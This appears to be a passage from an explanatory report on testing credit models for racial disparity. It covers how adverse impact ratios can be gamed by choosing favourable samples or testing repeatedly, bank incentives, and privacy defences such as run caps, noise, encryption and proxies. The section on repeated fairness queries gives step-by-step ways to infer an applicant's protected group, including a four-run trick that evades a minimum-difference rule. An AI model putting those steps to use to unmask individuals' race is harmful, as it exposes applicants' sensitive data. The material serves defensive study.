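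The result also depends on the subgroups being equal in size. If 70% of the Black applicants are type 2 and white applicants are still evenly split, the Black approval rate drops to 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 20 = 38%, and the AIR to 0.76. An ordinary test would then flag the model, but someone who wanted the model to pass could choose a test sample with more applicants from wealthy Black neighborhoods.

Gaming can happen without anyone intending it. Weber and colleagues warn that a training program set to equalize group averages may favor a few applicants, since that can be the easiest way to raise the average. Joint optimization is therefore open to this problem.

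One remedy is to test subgroups too. Weber and colleagues think this is practical for combinations such as Black women and white men, but doubt that anyone can list every subgroup that might matter. Small subgroups also give unreliable results. If a reviewer splits 500 Black applicants into ten subgroups of 50, a 40% approval rate in one subgroup has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Ten separate tests at the usual 5% significance level have a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm. It is probably better to choose a few well-justified subgroups in advance, such as ones based on neighborhood income, and make sure the sample has enough people in each.

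### Testing until something passes

Repeated testing can mislead a bank even if everyone uses the right metric on a reasonable sample. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a card model, and all of them have a true AIR of 0.80, meaning that each would score 0.80 on an unlimited number of applicants. The test sample has 500 applicants from the protected group, with an approval rate of 40%, and 2,000 others, with a rate of 50%. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically lands from the true value by chance, is approximately

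AIR × √[(1 − p₁) / (n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂) / (n₂p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. Here it is 0.80 × √(0.6 / 200 + 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.047.

A single version would have an average score of 0.80. The largest of 20 independent random errors is, on average, about 1.87 standard errors above zero, so the best of the 20 versions would appear to have an AIR of about 0.80 + 1.87 × 0.047 = 0.89. The developer would report a gain of 0.09 even though no applicant would be better off.

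The errors usually aren't independent, because the developer tests every version on the same people and most versions approve largely the same ones. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the part that varies between versions is √(1 − 0.9) = 0.32 times as large as the full error. The best of 20 then scores about 0.80 + 1.87 × 0.32 × 0.047 = 0.83.

| Versions tested | Best score, independent errors | Best score, errors correlated at 0.9 |
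| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 200 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

Comparing the versions with one another won't reveal errors they all share. If the sample happens to contain unusually strong Black applicants, for example, all 20 versions will look fairer than they are. A larger sample reduces both these shared errors and the errors specific to each version. With ten times as many applicants, the standard error is 0.015, and the best of 20 scores only about 0.83 even if the errors are independent. Small lenders are therefore more likely to overestimate how fair their models are.

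Choosing the version with the highest measured AIR is still worthwhile when the versions' true AIRs differ. Suppose the true AIRs vary around 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the measurement errors are independent, the best of 20 versions has a measured AIR of 0.90 and a true AIR of about 0.83, on average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the measured AIR is 0.86 and the true AIR is about 0.85. Correlated errors lead to better choices because errors shared equally by all versions don't change their ranking.

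In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas found a similar pattern in census records. They trained up to 100 random forests, picked the one with the smallest disparity on one set of people, and measured its disparity again on another set. Across 2,000 repetitions, picking from more models reduced the disparity on the new people, on average, and the models stayed about as useful. But the more models they picked from, the less likely the chosen one was to be truly the fairest. A bank that searches this way should expect some of the gain it measures to disappear.

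The stopping rule that Hays and colleagues proposed for such searches accounts for this luck, on the assumption that the luck doesn't shrink as the search goes on. Their guarantee covers how much one more model could be expected to help, but not the score of the model the bank has already chosen.

### How much a lucky test can hide

To find an extreme case, Black, Gillis and Hall randomly split mortgage records from Boston into training and test data ten times. Each time, they trained four types of model with software meant to reduce the gap between men's and women's approval rates. The last column of the table shows the split on which logistic regression did best.

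| Type of model | Average gap over ten splits | Gap on one split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 points | 6.7 points |
| Decision tree | 10.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Random forest | 9.5 points | 10.9 points |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 points | 8.4 points |

On a set of German loan records, logistic regression was the least fair model by a wide margin, with an average fairness gap of 9.2 points. On its best split, the gap fell to 0.8 points, and anyone who saw only that split would have picked logistic regression as the fairest. Reporting the average over ten splits would have prevented this mistake with very little extra work.

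This shows that discrimination hacking is possible and easy, but not that it is common. The researchers deliberately chose the most misleading split. The German data set also has only 1,000 records, so its results vary more from split to split than a large bank's would.

Luck can also make models look less fair than they are. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that choosing among a few individual models is unreliable in fairness experiments generally. When the researchers combined many models on the COMPAS data, the difference between groups in false positive rates was about 2 to 3 points, much smaller than many earlier studies had found. A bank could also combine its candidate models by averaging their predictions instead of choosing one, although it would have to explain the combined model to regulators and rejected applicants.

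### What banks did with their own risk models

None of these experiments showed a real lender gaming a fairness test. Weber and colleagues raise concerns about gaming but don't describe a case of it. The closest evidence comes from a different kind of bank model.

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that they can absorb losses. Under international rules that took effect in Germany in 2007, large banks may use their own models to help set the amount. A bank needs less capital for loans to borrowers who are less likely to default, so it saves money if its model underestimates the risk.

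Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied 45 German banks that moved, one group of loans at a time, to a system in which their own default estimates affected how much capital they had to hold. For several years, one bank's estimate of a company's chance of defaulting within a year could affect that bank's capital requirement, while another bank's estimate for the same company didn't. Estimates were 22% to 29% lower when capital requirements depended on them. Among the loans that looked safest, the banks put the average chance of default at 0.06%, but 0.53% defaulted.

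Several details suggest that the incentive was responsible. Banks that were short of capital underestimated risk more. Banks charged higher interest on the loans with low estimates, as if they knew these were risky. The bias appeared mainly in new loans. Banks didn't lower their estimates for existing loans when the new system began to cover them, a change supervisors might have noticed. Behn and colleagues don't think this was outright fraud. Banks may have given less weight to unfavorable information that called for judgment, such as doubts about a company's managers.

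Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the estimates that 15 large banks gave US regulators for loans they had funded jointly. Banks with less capital reported chances of default up to one percentage point lower. The pattern was stronger for loans to privately held companies, where there is more room for judgment. It also held when the researchers compared each bank with itself over time, so it didn't arise only because some banks are always more optimistic. They calculated that the bias could change a typical loan's risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital the bank must hold against it, by 33%. Slides for a talk with the same title put the reduction at up to 20%.

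These studies support the concern behind separating developers from reviewers. People with a stake in a model's output, and some discretion over it, tended to produce convenient numbers even though supervisors were watching. A developer with a deadline also has a stake in a fairness score, but the incentive is probably weaker. A low estimate of risk reduces the capital a bank must hold against each loan, while a good adverse impact ratio (AIR) mainly helps it avoid delays, rework and lawsuits.

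The studies give less support to separating developers from reviewers as the remedy. Separation works only if the reviewers have different incentives from the developers. Supervisors had approved the German models, and the banks had to validate them every year, but the estimates were still too low, probably because the whole bank gained from low estimates.

A bank can check fairness tests sooner than risk estimates. It may take years to find out that it underestimated defaults, but it can see approval rates as soon as it starts using a model.

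### What separation stops and what it doesn't

When separation keeps fairness test results hidden from developers, they can't tune a model to those results, either to cheat or by honest mistake.

However, a developer behind the full wall still learns whether each version of the model passed, and resubmitting until one does is a slow form of repeated testing. Suppose the threshold is 0.85 and every version has a true AIR of 0.80. With the sample above, each version has about a 1 in 7 chance of passing by luck. If the errors were independent, a developer would need about seven attempts on average to get a pass, and the fair lending team would then approve a model that was no fairer than the first.

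Separation also doesn't stop reviewers from choosing a model that scored well by chance. When developers hand over 200 candidates, the fair lending team tests them all on the same data and picks the one with the best score. If every candidate had a true AIR of 0.80, the chosen model's measured AIR would be between 0.84 and 0.93, depending on how correlated the errors were. The bank would overestimate how fair its model was even though no developer had seen the scores.

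Fairness reviewers may also care more about showing that they searched for a fairer model than about finding one. An engineer told Black and colleagues in their interview study that many institutions want a "credible performance" of looking for alternatives. A bank could put on such a performance by refusing any loss of accuracy, however small, or by using a search method that it expects to find nothing. Executives and the fair lending team make that decision, so restricting what developers see can't prevent it.

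A bank can game even a statistical guarantee. The stopping rule from Hays and colleagues depends on the dollar value the bank assigns to a smaller approval gap. If the bank in the earlier example had valued each percentage point at $100 instead of $10,000, it could have stopped at an expected gain of 0.5 points instead of 0.005, and the guarantee would have been just as valid. A bank could also get a guarantee for rerunning one training procedure without trying different inputs. Hays and colleagues present their method as one part of a proper search, so a reviewer should ask who chose the dollar value and what else the bank tried.

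Separation can even make some of these problems harder to notice. Developers know the data well, so they may be the first to see that a test sample leaves out a region or that a cut-off doesn't match the business plan. If the fair lending team hides its analysis from them, they can't point out such errors.

### Controls that don't depend on hiding results

Banks can use several other controls, with or without a wall:

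| Control | What it helps with | How someone could get around it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test data that nobody used to build or choose the model | Luck from repeated testing | Reuse the same data for every new version |
| Metrics, groups and cut-offs fixed in advance | A favorable choice of test | Write a lenient plan |
| A log of every run | Judging how much of the best score is luck | Run tests on an unlogged copy of the data |
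| A second test after launch | Overfitting, an unsuitable sample or a changed cut-off | Ignore the result |

Testing on untouched data is the most direct way to solve the problem of the 20 versions. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 has a 96% chance of reaching 0.85 on the original sample, although its true AIR is 0.80. On a fresh sample of the same size, it would score 0.80 on average and reach 0.85 only about one time in seven. But holding back data leaves less for everything else. Splitting the original 2,500 applicants in half raises the standard error of each test from 0.047 to 0.067.

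A lender can often avoid this by waiting for new applications. Calculating an AIR doesn't require knowing who repaid, so last month's applicants can serve as the fresh sample. Black, Gillis and Hall suggest that regulators could test lending models on a hypothetical population that lenders never see, much as they run financial stress tests on banks. They acknowledge that many machine-learning models have overfit even hidden test data, and recommend replacing the data regularly or using several sets. Federal regulators have less reason to run such a test since the 2026 rule change, but a bank's own fair lending team could run one.

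Even a fresh test needs a margin of error. If a bank measures an AIR of 0.85 on 500 protected applicants and 2,000 others, the true figure is probably between 0.76 and 0.94. Courts often expect people who allege disparate impact to show that the disparity is too large to be chance. Black, Gillis and Hall argue that a company claiming its model is fair should have to meet a similar standard.

Fixing the test in advance limits choices that fresh data leaves open. The plan should cover which groups the bank will compare, how it will estimate race, which applicants it will include, and which metric and cut-offs it will use. But the people writing the plan usually remember how earlier models scored and could choose accordingly. A bank could also commit to reporting many versions of the test. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, propose a "multiverse analysis", which evaluates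 a model under many reasonable combinations of choices. With two ways of estimating race, three cut-offs, two samples and two metrics, the card model would get 24 results. If it passed only 3, a developer would struggle to defend reporting only those.

Reviewers can use a log of test runs to judge how much to discount a good score. An AIR of 0.89 is encouraging after one run, but after 20 runs it may be due only to luck. If applicants' estimated race is available only through one program, that program can automatically record every test, including tests of models the developer later abandoned. One bank in the interviews caps the number of runs to stop developers from working out applicants' race, and such a cap also reduces overfitting. However, a log creates more records that the bank's opponents can request.

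The second test, run after launch, uses the bank's real applicants and the cut-off it applied to them. Applicants may have changed since development, so a lower adverse impact ratio doesn't prove that anyone gamed the first test. The bank can check by running the old and new models on the same recent applicants. If both models have lower ratios than before, the applicants have probably changed. If the new model has lost its advantage over the old one, that advantage was probably luck.

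A test after launch also lets the bank's opponents game the results. Laufer and colleagues show that someone who has the results can nearly always construct a rule that scores better than the bank's model. For example, the rule could approve exactly the past applicants who repaid, which makes it perfectly accurate on the old data, and approve every recent applicant, which leaves no disparity in the new data. No lender could use such a rule. They conclude that a court deciding whether a bank did something wrong should ask what the bank could reasonably have predicted before launch. A bank could show this more easily if it had kept its test plan, its log and its result on untouched data.

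## Giving developers fairness results without revealing who belongs to which group

One bank in the interviews by Black and colleagues lets developers estimate a draft model's disparities but limits how many times they can run the estimate. The bank's lawyer said a developer who ran the "automatic bias estimator" 150 times could "basically snuff out" the demographic information.

On a small test sample, a developer needs only two runs of the fairness test to find out which group a particular applicant belongs to.

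### What one more approval gives away

Suppose the estimator tests every model on the same 1,000 past applicants, of whom 200 belong to the protected group. A draft model approves 60 of those 200 and 400 of the other 800, so its AIR is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. A developer who wants to know one rejected applicant's group adds a rule that approves anyone with exactly that applicant's inputs and reruns the estimator.

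| Model | Protected applicants approved | Others approved | AIR | AIR to two decimals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 60 of 200 | 400 of 800 | 0.6000 | 0.60 |
| One more approval, protected | 61 of 200 | 400 of 800 | 0.6100 | 0.61 |
| One more approval, not protected | 60 of 200 | 401 of 800 | 0.5985 | 0.60 |

If the estimator now shows 0.61, the applicant is in the protected group, and if it still shows 0.60, the applicant isn't, so rounding to two decimals doesn't hide group membership.

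Coarser results make it harder, but not impossible, to infer an applicant's group. Suppose the developer sees only a pass or a fail, the threshold is 0.85, and the model approves 84 of the 200 protected applicants and 400 of the others. Its AIR is 0.84, so it fails. If the developer changes the model to approve one more applicant, it will pass only if that applicant is protected, because the AIR then rises to 0.85. A developer would need several attempts to find a model so close to the threshold, but even the full wall could reveal someone's group this way.

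A developer can also test several people in one run. If the developer approves ten more applicants, the AIR is 0.59 when none of them is protected, 0.60 when one is, rising to 0.70 when all ten are. Each count gives a different rounded ratio, so the developer learns how many of the ten are protected. If the ratio is 0.59 or 0.70, the developer also learns whether each applicant is protected.

Larger samples help a lot. With 2,000 protected applicants and 8,000 others, one more protected approval raises the AIR only from 0.600 to 0.601, and rounding usually hides the change.

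For a credit card, the estimator would normally use BISG estimates, so the developer would learn only an estimate of the applicant's race. Under the weighting method, approving someone with an 80% probability of belonging to the protected group would raise the AIR in the small sample to 0.608, compared with 0.601 for someone with a 20% probability. But the BISG method and the census tables are public, so a developer who has applicants' names and addresses could calculate the same probabilities without the estimator. The leak matters more for mortgages, where the bank often has applicants' own answers about their race, and at banks that remove names and addresses from the developers' data.

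### How many runs would expose the whole sample

*Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2022) examines how much developers could learn about applicants' groups from fairness results. It considers an institution in which a compliance team knows each test applicant's group, and developers know everything else about the same applicants, including how each model treats them. The developers may ask the compliance team for the difference between the two groups' approval rates.

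A developer can get the same information from an AIR. In the example, the developer knows that the model approved 460 people. If *a* of them are protected, then *a* / 200 = 0.60 × (460 − *a*) / 800, and the only solution is *a* = 60. So the developer learns from each exact answer how many of a known set of people belong to the protected group. Each answer gives one equation, with one unknown for each person in the sample. With 1,000 applicants, 1,000 suitably different models give enough equations to work out who belongs to the protected group.

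A developer can manage with fewer if the protected group is small. Most of the unknowns are then zero, and a technique called compressed sensing looks for the solution with the fewest non-zero values. The number of queries it needs grows in proportion to

N₀ × log(n / N₀)

where n is the number of people in the sample and N₀ is the size of the smaller group. The batches of ten show roughly why this works: when few people are protected, most batches contain hardly any of them, so one answer settles many cases.

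Hamman and colleagues tried this on census records of Black and white people, about 10% of whom were Black. They trained a model to predict high incomes, then made variants by adding a small random amount to each person's score. The variants averaged 86% accuracy, about the same as the original, so a reviewer who checked only accuracy would have had no reason to suspect them. The table shows the balanced accuracy with which the researchers recovered people's race. Guessing would score about 50%.

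| People in the test sample | Queries | Race correctly recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 25 | 63% |
| 100 | 40 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 100% |

With natural logarithms, the formula gives about 23 and 230 queries for these two samples, so full recovery took at most about 1.7 times the number the formula gives. At the same ratio, the sample with 200 protected applicants out of 1,000 would take roughly 550 queries.

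Other metrics can also reveal who belongs to which group. If the compliance team reports the size of the gap but not which group it favors, developers can still sort people into two groups. They can then tell which is which from the groups' sizes, or from knowing one person's race. A metric that covers only people who repaid reveals only those people's groups.

The attack requires developers to have the same test sample as the compliance team, get exact answers, and submit as many models as they like. Rounding the answers would probably have prevented the version with slightly altered scores from working. Rounding to two decimals changes an answer by 0.0025 on average, and in the same experiments random errors averaging 0.0007 reduced recovery from 100% to 67% in the 40-query case. The cruder method of changing one decision at a time still works with rounded answers, as the first example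 showed, but only on a small sample.

Hamman and colleagues ask whether answering so many queries could break the rules that keep protected traits from developers. They treat this as different from guessing someone's sex from, say, their working hours, because the compliance team's answers draw on the protected data itself. The result weakens one argument for banks sharing aggregate figures, which is that a single AIR can't enter anyone's credit score, because several hundred AIRs together could reveal who belongs to which group.

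### What a cap on runs can and can't do

A cap of 20 runs would prevent a developer from reconstructing the whole sample of 1,000, but it wouldn't protect a particular applicant, because two runs are enough to reveal that applicant's group. For the cap to work, the bank should count all runs on a given test sample, whoever makes them and whichever model they test. Otherwise, five developers with 20 runs each would have 100 between them, and a cap that restarted with every new model would let developers keep accumulating results.

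It also has to decide what counts as a run. An estimator that returns separate ratios for Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants produces three results at once, and a chart of the AIR at every possible cut-off produces hundreds. Gradually lowering the cut-off approves applicants one at a time in order of score, so anyone with the scores and a sufficiently precise chart could work out each applicant's group. Developers have good reason to want such a chart, because the business may not have settled on a cut-off.

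Honest developers may submit queries that reveal an applicant's race without meaning to. They are unlikely to write a rule to approve one named applicant, and two ordinary versions of the card model might differ on 40 applicants out of 1,000, in which case the change in the AIR reveals little about any of them. But a small change to a setting may change only one decision, and an automated search for a fairer model may test thousands of versions. Even though the developers aren't trying to learn anyone's race, the stored results may contain enough information for someone to work it out later. A bank that wants to be able to say its developers never had race data should therefore be more concerned about the automated search than about the occasional developer who tries to learn applicants' race on purpose.

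A dishonest developer who learned the race of the people in the test sample could use that information to train a second model that estimates race from the lending inputs. The information wouldn't directly help to score new applicants, because the people in the sample have already applied.

A developer can use four runs to get around a rule that refuses any run whose decisions differ from an earlier run's for fewer than, say, 50 people. The first run uses the original model. The second approves 50 more people, the third approves a different 50 instead, and the fourth approves both groups plus the target. Every pair of runs differs by at least 50 people, so the rule allows them all. Adding the first and fourth counts of protected approvals and subtracting the second and third gives 1 if the target is in the protected group and 0 if not.

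A better remedy is to test the models on applicants whom the developers have never seen. The developers then can't use the equations, because they don't know whose decisions they are changing. Hamman and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a shared test sample, and warn that a different sample may not represent the people the model was built for. A bank can reduce that risk by drawing both samples at random from the same applications. A hidden sample also makes it harder to overfit the fairness test. The developers must hand over a working model instead of a list of decisions, but they have to do that for the final review anyway. Someone who knows that a particular person is in the hidden sample could still write a rule to match that person, so a cap is still worthwhile.

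### Adding noise to the answers

The fair lending team can also blur each answer by adding a random amount, or noise. Differential privacy is a way of deciding how much noise is enough. The idea is that the team would be almost as likely to give the same answer if any one person had belonged to the other group, so the answer can't tell a developer much about that person. Formally, for any two samples that differ only in one person's group, and any set of possible answers,

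P(answer from one sample) ≤ e^ε × P(answer from the other)

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives a stronger guarantee. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that an applicant belongs to a protected group. If ε is 1, the answers can raise that to 40% at most. If ε is 5, they could raise it to 97%, which is little protection. The ε values of separate answers add up, so 20 answers with an ε of 0.05 each have a total ε of 1.

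The required noise depends on how much one person can change the answer. A simple method sets the noise for the worst possible sample, one with only two people in the protected group, where reclassifying one of them could move the approval gap by about 0.5. In the sample with 200 protected applicants, reclassifying one person moves the gap by at most about 0.006. Hamman and colleagues propose Attribute-Conceal, a defence that adjusts the noise to the actual group sizes without the adjustment itself revealing anyone's group.

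In the census experiment with 1,000 people and 400 queries, an ε of 10 gave an average error of 0.042 in the approval gap, compared with 0.216 for the simple method. The attack recovered race no better than chance in either case. At an ε of 100, the average error fell to 0.0002, and the attack still succeeded only 55% of the time.

An ε of 100 gives practically no privacy guarantee, so those results show only that this particular attack failed. The reported errors also look too small. For 100 people, 40 queries and an ε of 100, noise set by the paper's own formula would typically change an answer by about 0.27, but the reported average error is 0.0007. The experiment is decent evidence that a little noise defeats this attack, but not that the formal guarantee reduces accuracy so little.

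A bank could instead use a textbook method, adding noise to counts. It would publish one noisy count of the protected applicants in the sample and, for each run, a noisy count of those the model approves. Developers know the total approvals, so they can calculate an AIR. Changing one person's group changes each count by at most 1, so the scale of the noise must be (number of runs + 1) / ε. The table shows the resulting standard deviation of an AIR of 0.60, with a total ε of 1 and the same approval rates as before. The last column gives the error from testing on a limited number of people.

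| Test applicants (protected) | Noise, 1 run | Noise, 20 runs | Sampling error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 (200) | 0.034 | 0.36 | 0.068 |
| 10,000 (2,000) | 0.003 | 0.036 | 0.022 |
| 100,000 (20,000) | 0.0003 | 0.004 | 0.007 |

If a bank releases 20 noisy answers, the noise makes them useless with 1,000 applicants, but with 100,000 it is smaller than the error the bank already accepts. A large card issuer could therefore use strong privacy protection and still get usable results, while a small lender would have to choose between the two. The bank must still cap the number of runs, because it needs that number to set the noise.

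*P2NIA* (2025) proposes that a company give an auditor one privacy-protected data set instead of answering repeated queries. The auditor can then run any number of tests on it without weakening the privacy guarantee, so no cap is needed. A bank could do something similar by giving developers a column with each test applicant's group, after switching some entries at random. With two groups and an ε of 1, it would keep each true entry with a probability of e / (e + 1), or 73%. Developers who know the switching rate can correct for it when they average over many people. On 100,000 applicants, the typical error in the AIR would be about 0.02, however many models they tested. But the bank would be giving its developers a column about individuals' race, and a lawyer who objects to race data may still object even though 27% of the entries are wrong.

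### Leaving the data with a trusted third party

In *Fairer machine learning in the real world*, Veale and Binns (2017) looked for ways to reduce discrimination without having the organization using a model collect sensitive data. Privacy International's *Three approaches to mitigating hidden bias in machine learning* describes one proposal, in which a trusted third party stores the data needed to find discrimination and to build fairness requirements into a model.

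The fair lending team already has much the same role inside a bank as a third party would have outside it. Moving the data outside would help mainly if the bank wanted to show that nobody who gains from the model could see the data. But applicants would have to trust another organization with their data, which could then be stolen from one more place. The bank might also have to show the third party its model. *Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) raises these objections and proposes encryption as the answer.

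Some recent work on hiring combines the two. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) describes a system in which a third party collects sensitive information from job candidates who volunteer it and splits each answer into two pieces that reveal nothing on their own. The employer and the third party then calculate fairness metrics together without the employer seeing anyone's answers. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) examines whether people will accept such a system and volunteer the information. A US card issuer would also be limited by Regulation B, which seldom lets it ask about race.

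### Calculating on encrypted data

An applicant can split a secret between two parties with simple arithmetic. Suppose a 1 means that the applicant belongs to the protected group, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100, as a clock does at 12. The applicant picks a random number, such as 37, and gives it to one party. The other party gets 1 − 37, which wraps around to 64. Neither party can learn anything from its number alone, but the two numbers add up to 101, which wraps around to 1. Each party can add up its numbers from many applicants, and the two can then combine only their totals. More elaborate versions, known as secure multi-party computation, let the parties do other calculations on data that neither can read.

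Kilbertus and colleagues designed a system of this kind for a company and a regulator:

- **Testing a model.** Both learn whether the model meets a fairness requirement. The regulator doesn't see the model, and neither sees anyone's sensitive data.
- **Training a model.** The company gets a model that meets the requirement without learning anyone's group.
- **Checking a decision.** A rejected applicant can ask the regulator to confirm that the company used the model it had tested.

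On five public data sets of up to 65,536 people, a test took less than a second on a laptop. Training took between 1 and 111 minutes, far longer than without encryption. Accuracy stayed within 4% of an ordinary fair-training method. The system had trouble with COMPAS, the reoffending data set, where it had to satisfy a requirement for each of seven sensitive traits. Its models for that data set tended to predict the same outcome for everyone.

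In a bank, the developers could take the company's role and the fair lending team the regulator's. Encrypted training would then let the bank use joint optimization with a full wall between the two teams. The legal objection to joint optimization would remain, because race would still shape the model even if nobody could read the race data. The system also assumes that the two parties don't combine their pieces of the data, which is more plausible for a company and a regulator than for two departments under the same chief executive.

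Encryption also doesn't hide what someone can infer from the result. If two departments calculate an AIR without showing each other their data, and the developers see it rise from 0.60 to 0.61, the developers learn exactly what they would have learned from the bias estimator. Hamman and colleagues cite earlier researchers who made this point about secure multi-party computation. A bank that uses encryption therefore still needs a cap, noise or a hidden sample.

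*CryptoCredit* (de Castro, Chen and Polychroniadou, 2020), from J.P. Morgan's AI research group and MIT, is the closest attempt to apply encryption to a bank's own separation between developers and reviewers. The compliance team encrypts all the training data, including the ordinary inputs, and sends it to the machine learning team. That team trains one model without the protected trait and another with it, but can't read either model. The compliance team decrypts both models and looks for inputs whose weights differ significantly between them. It removes those inputs, and the teams repeat the process until no such inputs remain.

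They tried the method on census records of about 30,000 people, with age as the protected trait. In the linear model, being widowed or never having married was linked to age. After they reduced the seven categories of marital status to "married" and "unmarried", the model no longer showed a link, and accuracy stayed at about 83%. Training one encrypted logistic regression took about 45 minutes. The regression itself took only about 3 minutes, and a step that keeps encrypted results usable took the rest. The compliance team could help to shorten that step.

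This was a research test on public data. It checked for inputs linked to a protected trait and didn't measure approval rates, so the card model could pass it and still have an AIR of 0.75. Developers would also have to work without seeing their own data, which would make errors very hard to find. Chen later co-wrote the paper with Hamman and Dutta on how fairness queries can leak protected traits.

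### A working system at LinkedIn

LinkedIn uses encrypted fairness tests in production, as Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, report. The company splits the work much as a bank does. A product team has the members' identities, the model's scores and the outcomes, while a separate responsible AI team handles demographic data. A test works like this:

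1. The responsible AI team estimates each US member's race with BISG. It combines the estimates with answers from the roughly 6% of US members who have reported their race, after switching some of those answers at random.
2. Both teams encrypt their records and match them without showing each other who is in them.
3. The responsible AI team adds up the product team's encrypted results, weighted by the race estimates.
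4. The product team decrypts the totals and gets the disparity figures. The system then deletes all the data on individual members.

So the people responsible for the product see the results but never anyone's estimated race. LinkedIn has measured two of its ranking systems this way. The random switching protects only the members who reported their race, so LinkedIn relies on other rules to prevent anyone from singling out a person by comparing two results. It requires legal approval and a minimum number of people for each test, and prohibits some measurements. The four-run trick suggests that the minimum alone wouldn't be enough.

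Osoba and colleagues also considered storing a table of falsified race data, much like the column with switched entries. They rejected it because it would have created a lasting link between members and racial labels. Airbnb and Meta have measured racial disparities in other ways, with help from outside organizations. LinkedIn, Airbnb and Meta are not lenders, but LinkedIn's system shows that a large company can give a product team fairness results without giving the team even BISG estimates.

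### Building a stand-in for race

The designs so far give developers fairness results, but *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) proposes giving them a substitute for the data on race. Someone with access to applicants' race builds a formula that turns each applicant's ordinary inputs into a number, and developers use that number in place of race when they train or test models.

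The stand-in has to give the right totals for every model that developers might build, but it doesn't have to identify anyone's race accurately. For the model that approves 460 people, 60 of them protected, suppose each approved applicant gets a stand-in of 60 / 460 = 0.13 and each rejected applicant gets 140 / 540 = 0.26. The stand-ins add up to 60 for the approved and 200 for the whole sample, so a developer who uses them as weights gets the correct AIR of 0.60. But nobody could tell from a 0.13 or a 0.26 which group a particular applicant belongs to.

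BISG can fail this requirement. In the card example where weighting gave an AIR of 0.90 instead of 0.75, the approved applicants' probabilities of being Black added up to 332, but only 300 of them were Black.

Diana and colleagues prove that the true probability that someone with given inputs belongs to a group is always a perfect stand-in for group membership when comparing approval rates. Comparing error rates requires a further condition, such as race not improving predictions of repayment once the lender knows the inputs. Learning the true probabilities would generally take too much data, so Diana and colleagues also give methods for building approximate stand-ins from a realistic amount. These work for a limited family of models, which whoever builds the stand-in must specify beforehand.

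That limit matters for privacy as well as accuracy. A stand-in that has to work for more kinds of model must contain more information about individuals. If it had to give the right total for every set of applicants in a test sample, even a set of one person, it would have to match each person's actual group. A stand-in for simple scorecards could be fairly harmless, while one for flexible machine-learning models may come close to an estimate of each applicant's race. Developers who added new inputs or switched to another type of model might also need a new stand-in.

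A bank's lawyers would probably like this design least, because it would give developers a formula that estimates group membership from credit data, and using that formula in training raises the same objections as using race. However, the design lets developers test as often as they like without waiting for another team.

### What each design costs and where it would help

| Design | What developers learn | What the other party needs or sees | Main cost |
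| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capped estimator | A few exact or rounded AIRs | Race estimates and the draft models | Little money, but weak protection on small samples |
| Noisy answers | Approximate AIRs | Race estimates and the draft models | Accuracy, especially for small lenders |
| Trusted third party | Whatever it reports | Race data and often the model | Disclosure to another organization |
| Encrypted test | A verdict or an AIR | Neither side reads the other's data | Specialist engineering, and results can still leak |
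| Encrypted training | A finished model, or only which inputs to drop | Depends on the system | Slow computing and errors that are hard to trace |
| Stand-in variable | A rough formula for estimating group membership | Race data and a list of likely model types | Rebuilding it when the models change |

Of the designs that give developers some access to fairness results, only the capped estimator has been reported in use at a bank, and that published report relies on one lawyer's description. A bank that already has a capped estimator could easily improve it by using a large hidden sample and counting runs more strictly. A bank with enough applicants could then add noise to the results.

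Encryption would be more useful between companies than inside a bank, where the fair lending team may already see both the race estimates and the model. A bank that buys its credit card model from a vendor often can't inspect it, and the vendor shouldn't see the applicants' estimated race. An encrypted test would let them calculate an adverse impact ratio (AIR) without the vendor revealing its model or the bank revealing the race estimates.

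## Deciding whether to adopt a fairer model

Suppose a bank's current model has an AUC of 0.860 and an AIR of 0.74, and a search has found a candidate with an AUC of 0.857 and an AIR of 0.79. The fair lending team proposes the candidate, and the model risk team checks whether it performs well enough. The executive responsible for the product then decides whether to adopt it.

An engineer told Black and colleagues that bank policy allows an executive to decide that a fairer model "is not worth the cost". A bank lawyer said, "I don't think we have to make unprofitable decisions." Fair lending staff therefore rely on persuasion. Some point to recent settlements by other lenders, and one lawyer asked colleagues whether they would want their grandmothers to know what the bank was doing.

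Completely separating developers from fairness reviewers probably makes it harder to persuade developers to adopt a fairer model, because they can see how much predictive performance it loses but not how much fairer it is. For example, they can see that the AUC has dropped by 0.003, but not that the AIR has risen by 0.05.

Executives may also worry about setting a precedent. In a 2022 letter, *CFPB Tools for Ensuring That Creditors Do Not Rely on Discriminatory Models*, the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, the research nonprofit Upturn, and Zest AI, which sells software for finding fairer models, describe lenders that were willing to give up some accuracy on one model but feared regulators would ask why they hadn't done so on the others. All three organizations want banks to adopt more fairer models, and Zest AI would profit if they did, but the fear they describe is reasonable.

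### How much accuracy lenders will give up

A former regulator told Black and colleagues about several "0 change" companies, which accept no loss of performance. Another participant described modelers whose current model had a KS of 0.50 and who wouldn't consider an alternative at 0.49. (KS is the largest gap, at any cut-off, between the shares of defaulters and non-defaulters that a model would reject.) A third had heard modelers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. Other firms accept a loss of 1% to 2%, as in the searches over thousands of candidates.

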